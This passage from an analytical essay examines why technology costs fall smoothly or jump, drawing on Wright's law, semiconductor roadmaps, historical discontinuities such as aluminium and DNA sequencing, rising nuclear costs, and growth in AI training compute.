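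Refinement after launch can make best practice improve more smoothly as well. Hall (2003) describes how learning and feedback improve an innovation as it spreads. Hybrid corn kept improving in this way. Thirtle and Ruttan report that Dixon repeated Griliches's analysis with later data and found that adoption by farmers had exceeded many of the maximum shares Griliches had assumed. Griliches replied that the maximum should change over time.

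Suppose the process in the example cuts cost by only 25% at launch, and engineers take ten years to reach the full 50%. Best practice then drops from $100 to $75 immediately and falls by about 4% a year after that. If every user benefits from each refinement immediately, average cost falls by 3.6% a year in the first five years and 7.5% a year in the next five, compared with 4.6% and 6.0% without refinement. Refinement makes the decline in average cost less steady here, because it saves the most once most factories have adopted the process. But it also replaces half of the jump in best practice with a gradual decline, whereas slow adoption leaves the whole jump in place.

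## Is progress steady because effort is steady?

Slow adoption can't explain why the most advanced chips improved so steadily, but steady effort might. In the search models, costs fall at a constant percentage rate only if effort grows exponentially, and research effort on chips did rise many times over. It may have grown smoothly along with sales, or firms may have raised it whenever progress fell behind schedule. Both explanations assume that effort lowers costs, but economists disagree about how much of the decline would have happened anyway.

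### Learning or a trend?

If cumulative production grows exponentially, cost data fit Wright's law and Moore's law equally well. Nordhaus (2014) raised a further problem in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*. Cheaper products sell more, so a plot of cost against cumulative production mixes the effect of production on cost with the effect of cost on production.

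Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out his model in a simple form. Unit cost depends on both cumulative production, Z, and time:

c(t) = c(0) · Z^(−b) · e^(−at)

Here b is the true effect of experience, and a is the yearly decline that would happen without it. Demand grows at a log rate d by itself, and each 1% cut in price raises sales by another ε%. If everything grows exponentially, log cost falls by (a + bd)/(1 − bε) a year and log production rises by (aε + d)/(1 − bε). Someone who fits Wright's law to these data divides one by the other and gets

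α = (a + bd)/(aε + d)

This equals b only if a is zero. Take three imaginary industries with d = 0.05 and ε = 1:

| | No learning | Some of each | Only learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline that would happen anyway, a | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0 |
| True effect of experience, b | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Yearly fall in log cost | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Yearly growth of log production | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fitted α | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
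| Cost reduction from an extra doubling of cumulative production | 0% | 16% | 29% |

The data are the same for all three industries, and the fitted curve suggests that a doubling cuts cost by 29%. A government that subsidised production to get this saving would achieve all of it in one industry and none in another.

### A test from the Second World War

Separating the effect of experience on cost from the effect of time requires production that rises and falls for reasons unrelated to cost. Lafond and colleagues used American military production during the Second World War. Defence spending rose almost 30-fold between 1940 and 1942, and battlefield needs largely determined what the government ordered. In March 1942 the War Production Board, which oversaw war contracts, dropped price from its criteria for placing them and put speed of delivery first. Production rose quickly, levelled off and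 then fell, so cumulative production no longer grew exponentially.

Ford's M-20 armoured car shows what this makes visible. Production started in May 1943, peaked at 400 a month that September and dropped sharply by the spring of 1944. The labour hours per car kept falling anyway. (At the B-17 plant, by contrast, productivity stopped growing when Boeing scaled down production, but Lafond and colleagues found that this did not generalise to their data.)

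They assembled three datasets: monthly labour hours for 152 series, mostly aircraft with some ships and vehicles; an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products; and monthly contract prices for branches of the War Department. For each dataset, they estimated how much of the fall in log cost was associated with the growth of experience and how much with a constant time trend.

| Data | Average monthly fall in log cost | Effect of experience, b | Time trend per month | Share of the fall due to time |
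|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 0.066 | 0.22 | 0.022 | 33% |
| Unit costs | 0.008 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 60% |
| Contract prices | 0.008 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 54% |

The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), concludes that experience and outside technological progress mattered to a roughly similar degree. The evidence that experience matters is fairly strong, at least for labour hours, but the split is less certain. In the contract data, neither effect in the table is statistically significant, and the effect of experience disappears when each branch is allowed its own time trend. The split also depends on how much firms had produced before the war, which Lafond and colleagues had to estimate. Other plausible estimates often gave outside progress a larger share, though no more than about 70%.

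Some of the progress attributed to the time trend probably came from effort. For labour hours, the trend alone amounts to a fall of about 23% a year, faster than the total decline for 48 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies. Firms installed a lot of new machinery during the war, and military research grew very fast, but the regressions include neither.

Even with unusually good data, growth in experience explains the average decline much better than the fluctuations around it. Experience growth and the time trend together account for only 13% of the variation in monthly changes in labour hours. So if steady effort explains why costs fall smoothly, it does so mainly by keeping the average rate of decline constant.

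### How chipmakers set a schedule

Chipmakers had a way to deliberately keep the rate constant. In the industry's early years, they built much of their own equipment. Schaller (1996) recounts in *The Origin, Nature, and Implications of "Moore's Law"* that a Fairchild technician who made glass tubes for a bonding process at home eventually left to found one of the first equipment companies. As such companies took over making the equipment, chipmakers could no longer set the pace alone, because a factory can't print finer lines than its lithography tools allow, and those tools take years to develop.

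In late 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association published the *National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, a consensus forecast of the industry's technology up to 2010. Its central assumption was that Moore's law would continue, so it took the dates of future chip generations largely as given and worked backwards to what lithography, materials and other equipment would have to achieve by then. It covered about five generations, one every three years. A supplier could use it to decide what to develop and to judge when customers would need it. A tool that arrived too early would have no buyers, because the other parts of the process would not be ready.

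Shared dates don't guarantee that everyone meets them. If a new generation needs ten new tools and materials, and each has a 90% chance of being ready on time, there is only a 35% chance that all ten will be. A roadmap helps mainly by showing early which needs have no solution yet, so that companies can put more work into them or find a way around them, as they did when extreme ultraviolet lithography was late.

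Companies also had a strong reason to keep up. Schaller quotes Moore as saying in 1996 that the trend "sort of drives itself" because everyone in the industry knew a firm would fall behind if it did not stay on the curve.

This pressure existed before the roadmap. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes the race to sell 64-kilobit memory chips. Most American firms tried to include new techniques that would also prepare them for the 256-kilobit generation, and they ran into unexpected problems. Japanese firms instead improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Manufacturing costs fell quickly as volumes grew, so latecomers had high costs just as prices were dropping. Motorola and Texas Instruments kept pace only by redesigning their chips at enormous expense.

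Mollick argues that before foreign competition, the American delays would have pushed back the whole generation. Once there was foreign competition, a delay by one group gave another the chance to gain customers. Firms that tried to move too far at once also did badly in the market, which made large jumps less attractive. Schaller quotes a 1995 description of managers taking the same attitude towards researchers. They no longer asked researchers to leapfrog the competition, but told them to double the performance of the company's processors in 18 months or be fired.

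### Did the forecast make itself true?

Many writers call Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning it held because people planned for it to. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie discussed this view in his 1996 book *Knowing Machines*. According to Mollick, MacKenzie complained that researchers treated the trend as natural and hardly studied its causes. Carver Mead, a computer scientist who did early calculations on how far transistors could shrink, told an interviewer that Moore "gave us permission to believe that it would keep going". Moore came to agree. Van Gerven, in *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, quotes him as saying that the law "almost drove" the industry instead of just recording its progress.

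Customers' plans may also have mattered. The Computer History Museum says Moore first wrote his 1965 forecast as an internal document, to encourage Fairchild's customers to design computers around the most advanced chips. Schaller describes a later loop between hardware and software, in which programmers expected more memory and wrote larger programs, which led people to buy better computers. He cites a Microsoft executive's claim that software grew even faster than Moore's law, but the executive's own figures show slower growth. Microsoft Basic grew from 4,000 lines of code to about half a million in 20 years, or 125-fold, while doubling every two years would give 1,000-fold. Schaller concludes that the idea of a loop driven by expectations is neither confirmed nor refuted.

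The main difficulty for the prophecy view is timing. Component counts had been doubling for several years before Moore published his forecast, and he later told Mollick that even in 1975 he did not think anybody was planning their business around the forecast. Belief in the law therefore can't explain the first fifteen years or so of doubling.

However, those years were also less smooth than they look on Moore's chart. Moore plotted no chips from 1965 to 1968 because he found none close to the complexity that manufacturers could achieve. Mollick infers that the chips on sale then would have fallen below the line. From the late 1970s, memory density doubled about every 26 months for almost two decades. This fits the idea that competition and planning steadied progress. But the industry was also settling on fewer kinds of chips and more standard manufacturing processes, which would have made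 progress more regular and easier to measure even without a target.

Belief in Moore's law is also a poor explanation, because many people doubted the law would last. Schaller observes that people had repeatedly forecast its end and been wrong each time. In 1995 the analyst Dan Hutcheson expected the price per transistor to stop falling between 2003 and 2005, but by Intel's figures the cost fell until at least 2014. If the trend had depended on confidence in its long-term future, such doubts should have weakened it. To follow a schedule, a company only has to expect that its competitors will deliver the next generation on time.

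These objections don't rule out a moderate version of the prophecy view, in which a target can make progress more regular within the range that the technology allows. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* argues that material limits constrain how fast people can learn to shrink circuits, but that consumer demand and public statements about the pace also influence it.

### What would feedback look like in the data?

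Suppose an industry aims for a fixed line on the log scale and works harder whenever cost is above it. Let x be the gap between log cost and the line, and let extra effort close a fraction φ of the gap each year. Then

x(t) = (1 − φ)·x(t−1) + n(t)

where n(t) is a new shock. If φ is zero, this is the random walk from earlier, in which shocks last forever. If φ is above zero, each shock fades, and the typical gap stops growing. With yearly shocks of 0.15, as for solar modules, the typical gap is:

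| Share of the gap closed each year | After 1 year | After 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.15 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

So even weak feedback would make a long cost curve much straighter. In the data, good years would also tend to follow bad ones, with a correlation of −φ/2 between neighbouring yearly changes, and random-walk forecasts would have smaller errors than the method predicts. At φ = 0.3, squared errors twenty years ahead would be about 40% smaller than independent shocks imply.

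Farmer and Lafond found that consecutive shocks tended to reinforce each other and that forecast errors were larger than independent shocks would imply. Strong feedback towards a fixed line would have the opposite effects, so these findings are good evidence against it for a typical technology in their sample.

Most of those technologies were chemicals and metals, though, and the case for feedback rests mainly on chips. In the transistor and memory series, successive changes are slightly less correlated than yearly averaging alone would make them. Weak feedback or chance could explain the difference. Costs may also be the wrong measure, because the chip industry set its schedule for density and protected that schedule partly by accepting higher processing costs when extreme ultraviolet lithography was late. This kind of feedback makes density improve more smoothly but can make costs fall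 less smoothly.

The result also depends on how firms respond to a missed target. Suppose the target is a 10% cut every year, starting from $100, and in the first year the cost doesn't fall at all. A firm that wants to return to the original path must reach $81 in the second year, a cut of 19%. A firm that only wants to restore the rate aims for $90. The second firm never makes up the lost year, so shocks accumulate as they do in a random walk, even though the firm keeps the average decline near 10%.

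Chipmakers seem to have behaved more like the second company. The failure of charge-coupled memories brought the slowdown forward. Component counts then grew at the rate Moore had forecast but, according to Mollick, stayed below the levels Moore had forecast. Intel's 10 nm node arrived about three years late and did not make up the lost time either.

Unlike averaging, a target for the rate of progress could explain why the drift stays constant for decades while each year's shock persists. Cost data can't confirm this, because a technology with a constant drift and no target would produce the same pattern. A better test would be whether research spending rises after progress slows, which requires yearly figures for both.

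### Why a target is not enough

Announcing a target isn't enough to give an industry its own Moore's law, because some products have less room to improve. Engineers can keep shrinking the devices that process information because information takes up no particular amount of space, but an airliner has to hold passengers. Moore joked that if aviation had progressed like semiconductors, an airliner would cost $500 and circle the earth in 20 minutes, but might be the size of a shoebox. Other products are limited by efficiency. An engine that turns a third of its fuel's energy into motion can become at most three times as efficient, however much its makers spend.

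Shrinking also helped chipmakers because, for decades, it made circuits cheaper and faster while reducing their power use. In many other industries, improving one thing makes another worse. Bigger wind turbines, for example, were cheaper but plausibly harder to install, so a target for turbines alone would not have ensured a steady fall in the cost of wind power.

The chip industry has also missed targets, such as the one for 450 mm wafers. Transistor density could keep growing without larger wafers, so missing this target did not stop the main trend. But when an industry has only one route to its goal, progress stops if that route is blocked.

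Finally, the extra effort costs money, and that cost can grow faster than an industry's sales. Schaller reports that a chip factory cost $14 million in 1966 and $1.5 billion in 1995, adjusted for inflation, an increase of about 17% a year. If sales grow by only 10% a year, the cost of a factory relative to sales doubles about every ten and a half years. An industry that increases its effort whenever it falls behind a target can therefore keep up for decades and still fail, because each shortfall costs more to correct and firms eventually can't afford it or no longer find it worthwhile.

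They may then change the target instead. According to an archived Wikipedia article, *Moore's law*, processor designers say that since around 2010 the industry has progressed more slowly than the law predicts. Brian Krzanich, then head of Intel, defended the slowdown by pointing out that Moore himself had lowered the predicted rate in 1975.

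## When does a single invention break the trend?

Averaging, slow adoption and shared schedules make a sudden large fall in cost unlikely but not impossible. Technologies whose costs did jump or change direction are a good test of these explanations, because one can look for the condition that failed.

A cost trend can break through a jump in its level or a change in its slope. Suppose log cost has been falling by 0.10 a year. If it drops once by an extra 1.0 and then continues to fall by 0.10 a year, it stays ten years ahead of the old trend. If it instead starts falling by 0.20 a year, it is one year ahead after one year and thirty years ahead after thirty. In a random walk with drift, a jump in level is a very large shock, whereas a change in slope means that the drift is not constant.

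### Looking for jumps

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, searched history for sudden progress to help judge how likely AI is to progress in jumps. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions from social media, a bounty and image searches for graphs with abrupt changes, then looked for data on the cases that seemed likely to contain a jump. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the size of ships to deaths from syphilis.

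The researchers measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a quantity has been growing by 2 units a year and then rises from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, so subtracting the five years that passed leaves a jump of 95 years.

By this measure, slow trends jump more easily than fast ones. For the yearly rates of three technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, a jump would have to divide the cost by:

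| Technology | Usual yearly fall in log cost | Jump of 10 years | Jump of 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 2.7 | 22,000 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 150 | 5 × 10²¹ |

Of the 38 trends, 20 had a jump of more than ten years and 15 had one of more than a hundred. Many of the earlier trends were too short or noisy for this to mean much, so the researchers also judged which jumps clearly departed from an established trend. Twelve trends, or 32%, had a clear jump of more than a hundred years. Ten events caused them:

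| Date | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | Steamship *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
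| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A new ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

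The sample shows that very large jumps happen. The researchers regard 32% as a rough upper bound on how often they happen in technology generally, because they picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. The bound is only rough because they examined some trends for only part of their history.

The figure is an even worse guide to costs, because most of the trends measure a single feature of a product. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the six trends that measured how well a product served its main purpose had a jump of over a hundred years. The few cost trends, for books, explosives and cotton ginning, had no clear large jump either. Nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, but it is unclear whether they made explosive power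 cheaper.

The two AI trends in the sample, chess program ratings and the error rate in labelling images, had no jumps equal to even ten years of progress.

### How steady progress can produce a jump

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) suggests that the transatlantic flight of 1919 resulted from gradual progress. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles per hour, a speed the fastest ocean liners did not average until 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only six years ahead of the ships. Aeroplanes kept getting faster, but none had the range to cross without stopping until 1919. The one that did was about four times as fast as the best liner.

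A single invention can make costs fall faster, and if its adoption is delayed, it can also make them drop suddenly. Suppose the method in use costs $1 and its log cost falls by 0.02 a year, while a new method costs $100 and its log cost falls by 0.20 a year. The new method becomes cheaper after about 26 years. If everyone switches then, the cost curve gets steeper but doesn't jump. If poor reliability keeps the new method off the market for about four more years, until year 30, the cost suddenly drops by 55%, as much as it would have fallen in 40 years at the old rate. After that, it continues to fall ten times as fast as before.

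Jumps and sharp changes in the rate of progress tend to occur together. According to Grace, 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. However, part of this association comes from the method. The researchers generally recognised a faster trend only from its third data point, so they could count a sudden change in slope as a jump before then.

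### DNA sequencing in 2008

One of the best-known breaks in a cost curve occurred when laboratories replaced Sanger sequencing, the older method of reading DNA, with machines that read many fragments in parallel. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs*, which republishes official US figures, puts the cost of sequencing a human genome at about $3 million in January 2008 and $750,000 later that year. By 2022 it was about $500. DataHub describes the fall since 2001 as 190,000-fold, which implies an initial cost of about $95 million.

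By these figures, log cost fell by an average of 0.55 a year from 2001 to January 2008, by 1.4 within the next nine months, and by roughly 0.5 a year from then until 2022. The decline stayed fast until about 2012 and then slowed. The new machines therefore made progress very rapid for a few years but did not permanently steepen the trend.

Costs had already been falling so quickly that the drop in 2008 put them only about two years ahead of the old trend. *Next-generation DNA sequencing* (2008) reports that the new machines cut costs more than a hundredfold in three years. A hundredfold cut would put costs about five years ahead, or between eight and nine if the old machines had improved by only 0.4 a year. Neither lead would count as a ten-year jump by AI Impacts' standard.

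Fast adoption explains much of the abruptness, and the way the data were collected exaggerates it. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) tracked costs at the large sequencing centres it funded. Its figures up to October 2007 are for Sanger sequencing, and those from January 2008 are for the new machines. The new method's share in the data therefore goes from zero to 100% in three months, though laboratories had been adopting the machines since about 2005. The average cost across all laboratories would have fallen more gradually.

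The figures also leave out some of the centres' other activities, so sequencing makes up a large share of the measured cost. If sequencing were only half of a broader total, a 75% cut in its cost would lower that total by 37.5%. McNerney's search model also produces large drops when one component dominates the cost.

Planned effort contributed to the jump. In 2004 NHGRI began to fund new sequencing methods, aiming to cut the cost of a genome from about $10 million to $100,000 in five years. The chip industry used its roadmap to coordinate regular steps, but a research programme can also aim for one very large step.

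### Aluminium after 1886

In 1886 Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found a cheap way to make aluminium. They dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and separated out the metal with an electric current. Plunkert, in *Aluminum*, lists American prices per pound, in the dollars of the time:

| Year | Price per pound | Average yearly fall in log price since the previous date |
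|---|---|---|
| 1850 | $17.00 | – |
| 1872 | $9.00 | 0.03 |
| 1887 | $8.00 | 0.01 |
| 1895 | $0.587 | 0.33 |
| 1898 | $0.306 | 0.22 |
| 1939 | $0.200 | 0.01 |

The price had fallen by about 0.02 a year between 1850 and 1887. At that rate, the decline from 1887 to 1895 would have taken 128 years, so by 1895 aluminium was 120 years ahead of its trend. After 1898 the price fell slowly again. This pattern is close to a pure jump in level, spread over about a decade. Farmer and Lafond's forty-year series for aluminium can't include that decade, so it doesn't show the jump.

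The size of the jump depends on uncertain prices. Plunkert has no figures for 1888 to 1894. *Aluminum – the first 100 years and a look to the future* also gives a price of $8 for 1885, but Plunkert cites that article, so the two may not be independent. Science History Institute's *Paul Héroult and Charles M. Hall* instead attributes a fall from $12 to $4 to developments in the early 1880s, and a later fall to $2 to Hall's process. If that is right, more than a third of the fall in log price from $12 to the 1895 level came before Hall's process.

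The main competitor was a chemical process that used sodium to extract the metal. According to Today in Science History, Hamilton Castner found a cheaper way to make sodium and was selling aluminium for $4 a pound by 1889. Each pound of aluminium took three pounds of sodium at 25 cents a pound, so the sodium alone cost 75 cents. That was less than a fifth of Castner's selling price, but more than the price of a pound of finished aluminium in 1895. The price could fall below 75 cents only because the new process used a different physical principle and needed no sodium.

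There was also very little old capacity to replace. In the early 1880s, American producers made 1,000 to 3,000 troy ounces of aluminium a year, or at most about 200 pounds. By 1895 they made a million pounds. Because output grew at least 5,000-fold, the new process soon made nearly all the aluminium, whatever the owners of old plants did.

This growth makes the jump look much less unusual under Wright's law. Output doubled 12 to 14 times while the price fell by a factor of 13.6, so it fell 17 to 19% per doubling, close to the 20% of the aircraft industry's "eighty per cent curve". The calculation is crude because it uses annual output instead of cumulative production, and cheap aluminium also created much of the demand. But it shows that a sharp price drop over time can disappear when the price is plotted against production.

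Hall and Héroult's work in 1886 was part of an aluminium research effort that began in the 1850s and built on decades of work in electrochemistry, according to Distillations, a history of science magazine. Investment in production had been missing, and it came only once there was a process worth scaling up.

### Nuclear power

The cost of nuclear power changed direction, but no single invention caused it. Lang (2017) finds that costs in seven countries switched from falling rapidly to rising rapidly in the late 1960s and 1970s. According to the Institute for Progress, American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, and those begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Log cost therefore rose by about 0.22 a year, more than twice as fast as the long-run fall for solar modules.

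In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied 107 American plants and found that costs more than doubled with each doubling of total capacity. In three of the four standard designs built most often, the first plant was the cheapest, so switching to more expensive designs does not fully explain the rise.

Eash-Gates and colleagues divided the cost of a nuclear plant into 61 accounts, nearly all of which rose between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services and on-site supervision, made up 72% of the increase. The changes in the accounts did not average out because the same delays, redesigns and inspections affected most of them at once.

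New safety rules were part of this shared shock. Workers installed much less steel and concrete per hour after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that plants under construction at the time and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants, partly because regulators applied new requirements to half-built reactors. But costs had already been rising, so the accident did not cause the whole difference. For the containment building, which keeps radioactive material from escaping, Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety personnel interrupting work on site. Other causes included poor management and a new design with a much thicker steel shell.

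The choice of data affects how general the rise looks. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, point out that earlier studies covered only 26% of the reactors built between 1960 and 2010, and they collected data for many more. They used the overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it took no time to build. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that this measure leaves out interest and accuse them of using data selectively. Since interest adds up during long delays, overnight costs understate the increase wherever construction times grew.

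### Is computing one trend or several?

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, estimated the cost of a standard computation from clerks with pencils in 1850 to the personal computers of 2006. He fitted a line to log cost whose slope could change at the start of 1945 and every ten years after that:

| Period | Yearly fall in log cost | Main technologies |
|---|---|---|
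| Before 1945 | 0.01 | Manual, mechanical and electromechanical calculation |
| 1945–1955 | 0.45 | Vacuum tubes |
| 1955–1965 | 0.43 | Vacuum tubes, then transistors |
| 1965–1975 | 0.36 | Transistors, then microprocessors |
| 1975–1985 | 0.22 | Mainly microprocessors |
| 1985–1995 | 0.74 | Microprocessors |
| 1995–2006 | 0.61 | Microprocessors |

The series consists of at least two trends. The main break is best dated to 1944, though neighbouring years fit almost as well. The only other clear acceleration came in 1985, when no new kind of switching device appeared. The slope barely changed when transistors began to replace vacuum tubes in the mid-1950s. A common theory is that long trends consist of joined S-curves, in which each technology improves quickly, approaches its limits and gives way to the next. If a new technology takes over at the same cost and improves at a similar rate, the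 trend continues without a visible break.

Nordhaus's method can also hide breaks in the trend. Each line has to start where the previous one ends, so a jump in level can only appear as a steeper slope. The slope can change only every ten years, so the method can't isolate the effect of the microprocessor, which entered his data in 1971.

His measure of performance also changes over time. It relies mainly on addition speed until about 1944, then on broader measures, and from 1984 on standard sets of test programs. Both clear accelerations came at about the same time as one of these changes. For the first, this is probably a coincidence, because addition speed alone grew at nearly the same rate as his main measure from 1900 to 1978. That comparison ends too early to test whether the 1985 acceleration came from the change of measure. A direct test of addition and multiplication on a modern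 computer gave a total gain close to his, but it can't show when the gain occurred.

Progress in computing in the 1940s also looks more abrupt when measured by speed than by cost. The median machine of that decade was about 94 times as fast as the median machine of 1900–1939, but the cost of a computation fell only by a factor of 3.6 because early electronic computers were expensive.

An invention's effect on cost can almost disappear in a broader measure. In late 2005 one Dell computer cost $809, including $218 for the processor. Halving the processor's price would have made the computer only 13% cheaper. This is one reason the official price index for computers and related equipment fell by only 19% a year from 1969 to 2004, in logarithmic terms, while Nordhaus's cost of computation fell by 51% a year over nearly the same period.

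Other long series also depart from a single straight line. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* examines six series on data storage, data transmission and computation, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. A constant percentage rate of progress fits all six badly, but a gradually accelerating rate is consistent with the data. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) finds that the cost of computation has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, even after accounting for new types of chips and cloud computing.

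## Does AI training compute grow through many decisions or a few?

The cost of computation has fallen more slowly since the mid-2010s, but AI companies' use of it has kept growing quickly. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model. For the largest language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research institute Epoch AI. Its natural logarithm therefore rises by about 1.6 a year, three times as fast as the log cost of transistors fell.

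Unlike a fall in unit cost, growth in training compute doesn't require invention, because a company can spend more. By Epoch AI's figures, the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. On a log scale, higher spending therefore accounts for roughly three quarters of the fivefold annual growth in compute (ln 3.5 / ln 5 ≈ 0.78), and cheaper computation accounts for the rest.

### How steady is the trend?

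Epoch AI estimates that AI training compute grows fourfold to sixfold a year, with a 90% interval. Over six years, fourfold growth multiplies compute by about 4,000 and sixfold growth by about 47,000.

Epoch AI fitted a line to models from 2010 to May 2024 that were among the ten largest when they appeared, and found that training compute grew 5.3-fold a year. A line with a bend around 2018 fits better and gives growth of about 4.2-fold a year after the bend. That result excludes AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from DeepMind that used exceptional amounts of compute. With them included, the best-fitting bent line gives only 3.3-fold growth a year after 2018, so two models from one company can noticeably change the measured trend for the whole field.

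Epoch AI also checked the trend against later models. OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020. Growth of four- to fivefold a year from that point predicts 4 to 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of December 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra, released that month, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵, which is a good match, but the growth rate came from data that included Gemini Ultra. A forecaster with data only up to mid-2020 would have found growth of 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones. The lower rate predicts about a third of Gemini Ultra's compute, and the higher rate predicts more than five times Gemini Ultra's compute.

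Many of the data points are uncertain. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often estimates training compute from the model's test scores. For models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is about half a year of growth at the usual rate.

### Chips, speed and time

Training compute is a product:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

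Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieves. Epoch AI estimated how fast each factor has grown since 2018:

| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth in logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53-fold | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

The shares cover only these three factors. Utilisation seems to have risen by about 10% a year, but Epoch AI had estimates for just 22 models and left it out. The three growth rates multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 measured directly, because different models lack data on different factors.

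Chips get faster through the many improvements behind Moore's law, but those improvements reach AI companies in steps because manufacturers bundle them into new generations of chips. According to the dashboard, performance per dollar has risen by an average of 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat through mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

The number of chips and the length of training, which together account for almost three quarters of the growth in training compute, depend much more directly on a company's decisions. If those decisions are few, averaging across them does little to smooth the growth.

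### Counting the deciders

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Capacity (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 26% |
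| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10% |

The effective number of contributors, calculated from the squared shares, is 4.5. It would be 3.6 if Google DeepMind were at the top of its interval and the others were at the bottom of theirs. If five such developers fluctuated independently, their total would still fluctuate about half as much as one of them.

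Counting chip owners gives a somewhat higher number. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their capacity from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share of the world's AI computing power at about 25%, and Epoch AI puts the combined share of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71%. Even if the other four had equal shares and the remaining 29% were split among countless tiny owners, the effective number of owners would be below nine.

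Very large training runs are also rare. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a historical median of three notable models a year used more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run.

A developer's total capacity can grow quite smoothly because it comes from many contracts and buildings. OpenAI's data centres drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that, roughly tripling each year. But the developer makes a single decision about how much of this capacity to give to one training run.

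### The frontier is a maximum

The largest training run in the world belongs to whichever company is ahead, so it is a maximum over companies and not a sum. Suppose the largest run of each company strays from a common trend independently, by the same typical amount, and that these deviations in log compute follow a bell curve. The table shows how much the average and the maximum fluctuate, compared with a single company:

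| Number of companies | Fluctuation of the average | Fluctuation of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 58% | 75% |
| 5 | 45% | 67% |
| 10 | 32% | 59% |
| 100 | 10% | 43% |

A maximum is partly protected from one company's setbacks, because another company can take the lead. But adding companies smooths a maximum far less than it smooths an average.

The record for training compute has risen in large, uneven steps. After GPT-3, Epoch AI names Megatron-Turing NLG, PaLM, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra as record-breaking models close to the trend. xAI then took the record with Grok-3 in February 2025 and raised it with Grok 4 that July. The largest known run grew about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4. If these six later models were the only ones to set new records, each raised the record 3.4-fold on average. Grok-3 used about nine times as much compute as Gemini Ultra, which came out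 fourteen months earlier, while Grok 4 used less than 10% more than Grok-3.

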